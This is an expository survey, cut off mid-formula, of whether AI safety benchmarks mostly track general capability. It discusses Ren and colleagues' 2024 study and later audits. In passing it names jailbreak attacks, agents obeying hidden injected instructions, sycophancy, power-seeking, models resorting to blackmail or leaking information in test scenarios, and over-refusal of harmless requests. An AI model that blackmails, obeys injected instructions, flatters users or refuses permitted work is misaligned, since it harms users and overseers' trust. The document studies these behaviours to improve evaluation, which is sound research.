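For P, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9, since only the two weakest models have swapped places. For Q, it is 1 − (6 × 22)/120 = −0.1. If a company announces that its new model beats the old one on P, anyone who knew that the new model was more capable would have expected that result. They would learn something new from the same announcement about Q, because capability rank barely helps predict the result.

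But a low correlation with general capability doesn't make Q a good benchmark, since randomly assigned scores would also tend to have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues likewise don't take a low correlation as proof that a benchmark is good, though they do treat a high one as a warning.

They also correlated the safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model. Where nobody had published a figure, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models.

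Training compute is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the choice of the 12 capability benchmarks, which might favour some narrow kind of exam skill. But it isn't fully independent evidence. Base models rank in nearly the same order by compute as by capabilities score, with a correlation of 96.5 per cent, so a safety benchmark that tracks one will usually track the other.

### What counts as a high correlation

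The study reports correlations as percentages, so 0.9 appears as 90 per cent. A correlation isn't a percentage of anything, which makes it hard to judge how large a figure like 62 per cent is.

Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure similar things, correlate at 81.5 per cent. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at an average of 67.5 per cent, as noted above, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. If a safety benchmark correlates with the capabilities score about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with one another, it is hard to argue that it measures something else. The team treats correlations below 40 per cent as low.

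If safety benchmark scores were unrelated to capability, a model's safety rank among 26 models would typically differ from its capability rank by between ten and eleven places (taking the root-mean-square difference). The difference would be about eight places at a correlation of 40 per cent, about six at 67.5 per cent, and about five at 78.7 per cent, the figure for MT-Bench.

The 67.5 per cent figure is a slightly inexact comparison because it relates single benchmarks to each other, whereas the study relates each safety benchmark to a combined capabilities score. The study's appendix gives a closer comparison, the correlation of each of the 12 capability benchmarks with that score. For chat models, these correlations run from 61.5 per cent for MATH to 89.7 per cent for MedQA. Chatbot Arena, at 62.1 per cent, is near the bottom of that range, while QuALITY, at 88.8 per cent, is higher than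 ten of the 12. Being part of the score also raises the 12 benchmarks' correlations with it.

The team set the 40 per cent threshold by convention rather than deriving it. There is also no agreed way to classify benchmarks between about 40 and 60 per cent. Anyone who uses the test in a compilation would do better to record the figure than "high" or "low".

### The results for 2024 models

The table lists the study's main results for chat models, from the highest capabilities correlation to the lowest. ImageNet-A and PGD test image classifiers, and for these the team used ImageNet accuracy instead of the capabilities score.

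| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising natural photographs that mislead classifiers | 97.9% | – |
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Drawing inferences from text chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
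| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in short conversations | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Handling language tasks with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% | 61.5% |
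| AdvGLUE++ | Handling language tasks under stronger word changes | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding common American stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Refusing harmful requests with a computed string attached | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests inside prompts people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
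| BBQ (ambiguous) | Avoiding stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| PGD | Recognising images after small, calculated pixel changes | −41.8% | – |
| TAP | Refusing harmful requests that another model keeps rewording | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back to them | −66.8% | −66.8% |
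| WMDP (three parts) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

Robustness shows most clearly why the team distrusts arguments made in advance about whether a benchmark tracks general capability. ImageNet-A and PGD are both called tests of adversarial robustness, but the correlation with general capability is 97.9 per cent for ImageNet-A and −41.8 per cent for PGD. The team lists plausible arguments on each side. One is that resisting attacks shouldn't make a model more capable, just as resisting poison doesn't make a person cleverer. Another is that a few altered pixels would hardly fool a superintelligent system, so the problem will disappear as models improve. Neither argument would lead one to expect such different results from the two benchmarks.

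In these results, fixed collections of difficult examples tend to track capability, while attacks optimised against models or written to get round their refusals don't. For example, AdvGLUE, which adds typos, paraphrases and distractions to ordinary GLUE tasks, correlates with capability at 65.5 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for the ordinary tasks. The changes made the test harder, but it still ranked the models in much the same way.

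Jailbreak resistance had a much stronger negative correlation with general capability in base models than in chat models. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2 per cent in base models and −31.4 per cent in chat models. A likely explanation is that base models haven't been trained to refuse, so the more capable ones are better at carrying out harmful requests. Developers train chat models, to varying degrees, to refuse, which would weaken the correlation.

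Of the three machine ethics benchmarks, only ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, tracks capability. The other two test behaviour, and a model can know what people consider wrong and still flatter its users. Ren and colleagues mention this distinction between knowledge and propensity as a possible explanation, but warn readers not to rely on it without measuring. Their appendix partly supports the warning. All the parts of ETHICS test knowledge, yet their correlations with capability range from 38.8 per cent for deontology (duties and rules) to 75.0 per cent for utilitarianism.

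Instruction-following benchmarks with checkable answers also vary in how strongly they correlate with capability. IFEval, which tests requirements such as a word count, has a correlation of 57.8 per cent among chat models. RuLES tests whether a model keeps to given rules in a short scenario. Its basic tests have a correlation of 41.6 per cent, but this drops to 16.1 per cent when the user tries to trick the model into breaking a rule. This is some evidence that following instructions under pressure is a different skill from following them without it.

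### Reading negative correlations

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects. The team reversed its scores, so a model that gets more questions right scores lower on safety. A correlation of −87.5 per cent for biology therefore means that models that know more in general also tend to know more about dangerous biology. Someone who only checks whether a correlation is below 40 per cent could easily misread this result, because WMDP tracks capability about as closely as QuALITY does, but in the opposite direction.

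Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude, correctly, that WMDP isn't prone to safetywashing. Training a larger model would lower the score, so a developer who reports an improvement has either removed dangerous knowledge or made the model worse. An overview needs to report both the size of a benchmark's correlation with capability, which shows how closely the two track each other, and its sign, which shows whether scaling alone would look like progress.

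The correlation also doesn't measure how much scores vary between models. On MACHIAVELLI, they hardly changed from one model to the next. Ren and colleagues measure this variation with the slope of the line through the data, but mention it only briefly. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that the slope adds only the spread of the benchmark's scores to what the correlation already shows, and that reporting the spread directly would be clearer. One author largely agreed. If the best and worst models differ by two points on a benchmark, a company has little improvement to advertise even when the correlation is 95 per cent, and a safety technique that adds ten points will stand out.

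### Calibration and the choice of metric

Whether a safety property tracks general capability can depend on how researchers score it. For example, two common measures of calibration give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

The Brier score is the average squared error, (*c* − *y*)², over a model's answers, where *c* is the model's confidence in its chosen answer and *y* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always states 90 per cent confidence scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a much better score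 because it is right more often.

Ren and colleagues explain this by splitting the squared error into two parts. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers that are right among those given with confidence *c*, then

average of (*c* − *y*)² = average of (*p*<sub>c</sub> − *c*)² + average of *p*<sub>c</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>).

The first term on the right measures calibration and is zero for both models. The second, the refinement term, shrinks as a model becomes reliably right, and it makes up all of the 0.24 and the 0.09. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the first term alone, so it is also zero for both models.

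A worse-calibrated model can even get a better Brier score. A third model that is right 90 per cent of the time but assigns 100 per cent confidence to every answer has a calibration term of 0.1² = 0.01 and a refinement term of 0.09. Its total of 0.10 is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.24 of the weaker model that never overstated its confidence.

Real models showed the same pattern. The team compared each metric with accuracy on the same test, again reversing the scores so that higher was better. On MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with the chat models' accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. For image classifiers on ImageNet, the figures were 98.5 and 15.2 per cent. The difference was a little less clear on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where the correlation for RMS calibration error reached 47.9 per cent, above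 the team's threshold for a low correlation. A standard adjustment of the models' confidence reduced it to −7.0 per cent.

The Brier score still works reasonably well for comparing two calibration methods on one model when accuracy is roughly fixed. It misleads when someone compares different models and attributes the difference in scores to calibration.

TruthfulQA has a similar problem, because its correlation with capability depends on how it is scored. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common false belief. They count "No comment" as truthful, since it asserts nothing false, so they also rate whether an answer is informative. In the 2024 study, the multiple-choice version correlated with capability at 81.2 per cent among chat models. When the models wrote their own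 answers, the correlation was 72.9 per cent for answers that were both truthful and informative, but only 32.8 per cent for truthfulness alone. The questions are the same in all three cases, so readers can't tell how closely the benchmark tracks capability from an overview that omits the scoring method.

### What the authors concluded

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with general capability. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark report this correlation, and that designers look for safety properties that don't rise with capability. They also recommend that developers claim improved safety only where safety has improved relative to general capability, and that they recheck the correlations whenever they adopt a new training technique.

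The one-half share shouldn't be taken as an estimate for the whole field, because the team chose well-known benchmarks, left out areas without any, and could have divided the benchmarks differently. Counting WMDP's three parts separately, for example, would lower the share.

If a benchmark captures a safety property and its scores rise with capability, the property will probably improve as models do, so the advice to safety researchers is to spend their time on something else. The title of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* refers to Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he observed that methods able to use more computation tend to overtake cleverer methods that can't.

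A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability may mean that the problem will shrink without special effort, or that the benchmark misses the part of the problem that won't. This caveat appears in a footnote to the post. A funder can't tell from the correlation which is true. In the first case the funder can move on, while in the second the area needs a better benchmark and perhaps more money.

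A high correlation may also result from earlier safety work. One reader of the post objected that more capable models often come out later and may have had more safety training, so the two would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. The reader also said a developer could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. An author replied, agreeing that the correlations depend on the set of models and don't establish a cause, and suggested comparing models that had similar training. The team says that ideally researchers would find techniques that make safety rise with capability. If they succeed, the benchmark will start to look like a capability test, and a compiler who removes the area from the overview for that reason will be leaving out successful safety work.

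Correlations also change over time. When Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 and other models in 2021, larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in one family was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller, apparently because larger models had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. Lin and colleagues suggested that changing the training objective was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making models larger. By 2024, the more capable models were doing better on the same questions. The correlation for sycophancy may reverse in the same way, according to the forum post.

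The recommendation to design better benchmarks has had at least one direct result. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They put a model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as drafting a press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral contexts to establish what it takes to be true, and check whether its earlier statement contradicts this. Among 27 models, accuracy correlated with training compute at 87.3 per cent and honesty at −59.9 per cent. The honesty score counts evasive answers as honest, so it measures the avoidance of outright lies more than candour. Still, the results show that researchers can separate a mixed concept like truthfulness into parts that correlate very differently with training compute.

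Other researchers have since extended this kind of audit, for instance to tests of AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026).

### Benchmarks designed for other purposes

One objection to the headline result is that several of the benchmarks at the top of the table weren't designed to measure safety, so they unsurprisingly measure something else. The original papers mostly support this objection.

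Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced both of the benchmarks that the 2024 study uses for alignment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including mathematics, coding, reasoning and two kinds of general knowledge. The researchers wrote that they designed it to distinguish chatbots by core capabilities as well as to reflect human preferences. Its 78.7 per cent correlation with general capability suggests that it does distinguish them by capability.

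Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents the site as a way to rank models by user preference and mentions safety benchmarks as a separate kind of test. An automatic filter flagged only 3 per cent of user requests as unsafe, which means that few votes can have depended much on whether a chatbot should have refused.

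QuALITY is even further from safety. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test whether models can understand passages of about 5,000 tokens, more than most models of the time could process. It entered the safety literature because researchers later used it in experiments on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check.

GPQA is the exception, since its designers had safety research in mind and hoped its difficult questions would "enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Such an experiment tests whether a person who couldn't answer alone can find the correct answer with an AI system's help, whereas a model's own score on GPQA measures its scientific knowledge. The questions have to be hard for the experiment to work, so a correlation with capability isn't a defect in them.

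Removing these four benchmarks lowers the headline figure from half to a little over a third. The table has 20 rows, and Ren and colleagues treat the benchmarks in the first ten as open to improvement through capability alone. Without the four, six of 16 remain. The objection fails for TruthfulQA, one of the six, because Lin and colleagues designed it with deception and malicious use in mind.

Ren and colleagues can reply that people don't always use a benchmark for its original purpose. Their best example is BBQ, a test of social bias in two halves. The first half asks questions that the text doesn't answer, where a biased model falls back on a stereotype. The second half, which the designers included only for comparison, asks questions that the text does answer. Scores on the first half have a −37.3 per cent correlation with capability, compared with 76.8 per cent for the second. According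 to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported results from the second half as a safety metric. They also describe how early work on image corruption used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers returned to metrics that didn't.

This reply is convincing as a warning about how companies report results, but less so as a criticism of the research areas, since a poor choice of benchmark for alignment or scalable oversight doesn't show that the area has nothing distinct to measure. The team goes further and concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine learning research. In the forum post, they limit this to chains of abstract argument about how deep learning behaves, and say that broader speculation can still be useful. This narrower claim is much closer to what their data can support.

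The study also doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues started from the observation that users strongly prefer fine-tuned chatbots to their base models, even though the two score almost the same on tests like MMLU. The 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench instead comes from comparing chat models that had all been fine-tuned already. Ren and colleagues do report that some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so capability clearly matters a lot. But measuring what fine-tuning itself contributed would require testing each model before and after it.

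## What later audits found and what a correlation cannot show

Ren and colleagues' main test compares each safety benchmark with general capability, so it doesn't show whether two benchmarks for the same safety property agree. If two tests of social bias rank the same models in unrelated orders, at least one of them probably fails to measure part of what people mean by bias, whether or not either correlates with capability. Several audits from 2026 also compare benchmarks for the same property with each other, using newer models and tests of AI agents.

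### Do tests of the same property agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They dropped four benchmarks where the best model barely beat the median and four more where the ranking seemed to depend on whether models followed the required answer format, leaving 48. The models come from 31 families and include GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are newer than those in the 2024 study but well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

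Desai and colleagues examined construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Social scientists check whether tests of the same concept produce similar rankings and whether tests of different concepts produce less similar ones. The team sorted the benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and privacy, mostly by how their designers had described them. They then calculated Spearman correlations between all pairs of benchmarks.

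Capability benchmarks passed the first check, since benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. They failed the second because a reasoning benchmark agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks. These results give some support to summarising capability in one number, as Ren and colleagues did. Safety benchmarks did worse on the first check, with an average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept 0.29 lower than for capability. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. A word like "bias" may cover several behaviours that don't go together, such as guessing from stereotypes and treating loan applicants unequally, so Desai and colleagues don't take the low correlations as evidence that the benchmarks are badly made.

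Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. The difference is too small to strongly confirm the 2024 study. Ignoring the sign of each correlation, the correlations with capability were larger by an average of 0.04. The difference was 0.04 for models from before October 2024 and 0.06 for later ones.

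The correlations with capability are strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, as they were for the test of dangerous knowledge in the 2024 study, so higher capability wouldn't be mistaken for higher safety on those benchmarks.

A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal had an average correlation of −0.42, with both scored so that higher is better. Models that turned down more harmful requests therefore tended to turn down more harmless ones too. A company that reports only the refusal score can improve it by making its model refuse more of everything.

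Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual questions. They used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then checked which version better predicted answers they had held back. Accuracy here means the chance that the formula rates a correct answer as likelier than an incorrect one. Separate abilities improved it by only 0.012 for pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark, the same as for two capability benchmarks. For pairs of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks the gain was 0.062.

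The two analyses sometimes disagree. CALM, a bias benchmark, has a correlation of 0.57 with EntityMatching, in which a model decides whether two database records describe the same thing. Yet modeling separate abilities instead of one improved the predictions for this pair by 0.063, as much as for refusal and over-refusal. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models fairly similarly even when a single ability explains the individual answers poorly.

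### Testing whether BBQ accuracy belongs under reasoning

Desai and colleagues used a relabelling test to ask whether a benchmark would fit better under a different concept. The statistic is

*R* = average |ρ| with benchmarks for the proposed concept − average |ρ| with other benchmarks for the current concept.

Suppose a bias benchmark correlates at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with three reasoning benchmarks, and at 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 with three other bias benchmarks. Ignoring signs, *R* = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the benchmark is closer to reasoning. To estimate the uncertainty, the team recalculated *R* 5,000 times on random draws of whole model families.

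For accuracy on BBQ, the social bias test, *R* was 0.15 in favour of reasoning, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.23. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly about what the text implies. The accuracy figure also includes the half of BBQ in which the text does give the answer, and Ren and colleagues had already found that accuracy on this half correlates with capability. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy, sometimes as their only result on bias.

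The same test moved a fairness benchmark from the DecodingTrust collection towards knowledge, with *R* = 0.14. In this benchmark, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and loses points if its predictions differ by race or sex. Models that know more about real inequality may produce larger gaps, which would explain why the correlation with knowledge is negative. This is weaker evidence than the BBQ result because the team chose the benchmark after seeing how strongly it correlated with knowledge. As a control, they tried to move OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, towards three capability concepts, but it did not move (*R* between −0.62 and −0.52).

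A positive *R* doesn't prove that a benchmark measures the proposed concept. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so even a moderate correlation with reasoning can move one of them out of the group. The test is most useful for finding benchmarks whose questions someone should read.

### The effect of scoring format

Scores on two benchmarks may also correlate because the benchmarks are graded in the same way. Desai and colleagues compared three formats: multiple-choice questions, short answers that must match a key, and free text graded by another language model. They used a regression to test whether a shared format or a shared concept better predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they grouped the formats only by whether a model did the grading, it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

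These figures probably overstate the importance of format. The regression covers benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A language model grades all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so comparing formats is nearly the same as comparing refusal with capability. The exception is a multiple-choice version of a refusal test, which ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the free-text refusal tests. That may not be due to format alone, because choosing the safer of two options is also a different task from refusing a request.

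The team's results on bias distinguish the two explanations better. The average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different biases within a benchmark than between benchmarks with the same target. If gender bias and racial bias were distinct properties that benchmarks measured well, two benchmarks for gender bias should instead agree more than the gender and race scores from a single benchmark.

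### Four safety tests for agents

*Safety, or Just Capability?* covers four benchmarks for AI agents. In R-Judge, a model reads a record of what an agent did and judges whether the agent acted unsafely. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful multi-step tasks. Five independent researchers ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

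They found that a model can do well on R-Judge without reading the records. The headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Let π be the share of records that are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its verdicts are right for a share π of the records, so its precision is π. This gives

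F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 301 of 571 records are unsafe (π = 0.527), so labeling every record unsafe gives F1 = 1.054/1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The choice of metric also determines whether R-Judge seems to track capability. The table compares four metrics, with correlations for 20 models.

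| R-Judge metric | Score for always answering "unsafe" | Score for always answering "safe" | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the next two) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall (unsafe records caught) | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity (safe records recognised) | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Specificity is the safety metric that tracks capability least, but a model that labels every record safe gets a perfect score on it. Balanced accuracy is harder to game and has a much higher correlation with both capability tests.

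The researchers also describe an early finding that disappeared when they included more models. With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what one would expect from two unrelated rankings of seven models.

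The relationship between capability and safety also depended on the kind of behaviour tested. The researchers measured static knowledge by averaging standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. Among 20 models, this measure had a correlation of 0.60 with success on retail tasks that an agent completes over several turns of conversation. Among 21 models, it had a correlation of −0.44 with safety in fictional scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leak information. The negative correlation is uncertain, since its interval runs from −0.85 to 0.09 and it weakened to −0.16 when the researchers extended the sample to 40 models. There is stronger evidence that knowledge correlated more positively with task success than with safety. On the 20 models with both results, the difference between the two correlations was 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48.

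The two safety tests that agreed most clearly were AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreak resistance. After the researchers adjusted for static knowledge, the correlation across 19 models was 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that they measure the same thing, but not that either measures safety in general.

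### Two broader reviews

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. It measured how well the four benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. *W* was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, while four random rankings would give 0.25 on average. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, but hidden instructions in AgentDojo succeeded against them almost every time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo.

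This is good evidence that one agent-safety score can't replace another. It is weaker evidence that the benchmarks measure independent properties, which is one reading Li and colleagues suggest. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent, one of the four benchmarks, so it could barely rank them. With so few models, the study could also have missed moderate agreement among the other three benchmarks.

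Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 per cent test only risks that the designers had defined in advance. In 79 per cent, the main result is the share of cases a model passes or fails, with no allowance for how serious each failure is. Only 34 per cent include an explicit statement of the risks they cover.

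Their proposed remedy is to multiply a model's failure rate on each topic by how often real users raise that topic. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of harmful requests about self-harm (97.8 per cent) and hate or toxicity (95.1 per cent), but after weighting, the expected failures per 100,000 user requests are about 1 for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity. A capabilities correlation uses only the order of the models' scores, so it cannot show how much harm those scores imply.

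### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation describes the models in the sample, and small samples leave a lot of room for chance. An approximate 95 per cent interval for a Spearman correlation from *n* independent models is

tanh(artanh ρ ± 1.96 × √(1.06/(*n* − 3))).

For the correlation of −0.64 found with seven models, this gives an interval from −0.94 to 0.25, so the apparent trade-off was not distinguishable from zero. For a correlation of 0.40 among 26 models, the size of the 2024 study's chat sample, the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.69. Many benchmarks near that study's 40 per cent threshold could therefore belong on either side of it. The true uncertainty is larger, because models from the same family share training data and methods and so aren't independent.

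Correlations also change when developers change their training methods. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, the test of dangerous knowledge, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model knows 80 per cent of the answers but declines two thirds of all questions, whether or not it knows the answer. It would score about 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. If developers trained all their most capable models to refuse like this, the strong negative correlation between WMDP safety and capability could vanish even though the models knew as much as before.

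A low correlation may simply mean that a benchmark is noisy. Random error weakens an observed correlation roughly according to

observed ρ ≈ true ρ × √reliability,

where reliability is the correlation between scores from two equivalent versions of the safety test, and the capability measure is assumed to have little error. If safety scores without any noise would have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, a test with a reliability of 0.25 would show only 0.4. A designer could achieve this by cutting the number of questions, which would make the benchmark worse. Clumsiness can also lower the correlation. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can get a good score because it couldn't finish the job.

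A high correlation with capability doesn't make a safety property unimportant. Suppose three medical models, each more capable than the last, make errors in 10, 6 and 4 per cent of prescriptions. Safety and capability then have a correlation of 1. A hospital that uses the best model for 50,000 prescriptions still gets 2,000 errors, and it has good reason to pay for work that would reduce them before the next model does.

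A correlation across models also doesn't show what a particular method does to one model. Suppose a truthfulness benchmark correlates at 0.9 with capability, and a team trains a single model to withhold claims it can't support. The model's false statements fall from 30 to 20 per cent of answers, while its score on a general exam stays at 60. The team has made differential progress on a benchmark that mostly tracks capability.

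Finally, a shared cause can produce a correlation, as a reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected. Suppose one company makes the three most capable of six models and invests heavily in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Another company makes the other three and invests little in post-training.

| Model | Company | Capability rank | Safety rank |
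|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heavy investment | 1 | 3 |
| B | Heavy investment | 2 | 2 |
| C | Heavy investment | 3 | 1 |
| D | Light investment | 4 | 6 |
| E | Light investment | 5 | 5 |
| F | Light investment | 6 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 16)/210 = 0.54. Within each company, however, the more capable model is always less safe, so the correlation is −1. The positive figure comes entirely from the difference between the companies.

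Real models also differ by company. In the extended sample of *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between static knowledge and safety in the fictional scenarios was 0.71 among five Anthropic models and 0.59 among eight from OpenAI, but −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four from Mistral. These figures are unreliable because there are so few models per company. But three models with nearly the same static knowledge scored very differently on safety in these scenarios, with 0.99 for o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. Something other than knowledge must explain much of that difference. Post-training is a plausible candidate, though the study can't confirm it.

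### Running and reporting the test

Li and colleagues recommend that every new agent-safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability benchmarks, much as Ren and colleagues had recommended for safety benchmarks in general. The following steps would make these correlations easier to interpret.

1. Choose the benchmark's version and metric before calculating anything, and orient the scores so that higher means safer. Work out what a model would score by always giving the same answer. If that beats real models, use another metric.
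2. Choose as many models as the budget allows, from many families, and keep base models separate from chat models. Even 50 independent models give an interval from 0.13 to 0.62 around a correlation of 0.40. Desai and colleagues have released their results for 53 models, so designers of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and reuse the capability scores.
3. Record the date, the scoring format, any model used as a grader, and how the scoring treats refusals and unusable answers. On InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B gave usable output in only 116 of 300 cases. Its safety score is 12 per cent if the rest count as failures and 74 per cent if they count as safe.
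4. Check that the safety scores differ enough to rank the models, and that two random halves of the benchmark rank them similarly.
5. Calculate the correlation, then estimate its interval by family. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, recalculate, repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.
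6. Repeat the calculation with each developer left out in turn, and separately for older and newer models. If the benchmark exists in a second scoring format, run that too.
7. Publish the figure with its sign and these details, and say which risks the benchmark covers.

An entry in a field overview could then read: "The correlation with general capability was 0.45 (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.74) across 32 chat models from 11 families, tested in June 2026. Another model graded the free-text answers, and refusals counted as safe. When any one developer is left out, the correlation is between 0.31 and 0.52."

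## Deciding on preference fine-tuning and instruction-following

Someone compiling an overview of AI safety research mostly has to judge single papers, and a correlation between benchmarks doesn't settle whether a given paper on RLHF belongs. That is hard to decide partly because RLHF turns everything a rater liked about an answer into one number.

### How usefulness and harm avoidance enter one reward

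*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its language model at the time, into an assistant called InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, collected good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. They then applied RLHF to the fine-tuned model.

To gather comparisons, they had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They used the pairs to train the reward model, which reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number *r*(*x*, *y*). The loss for one pair is

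loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>),

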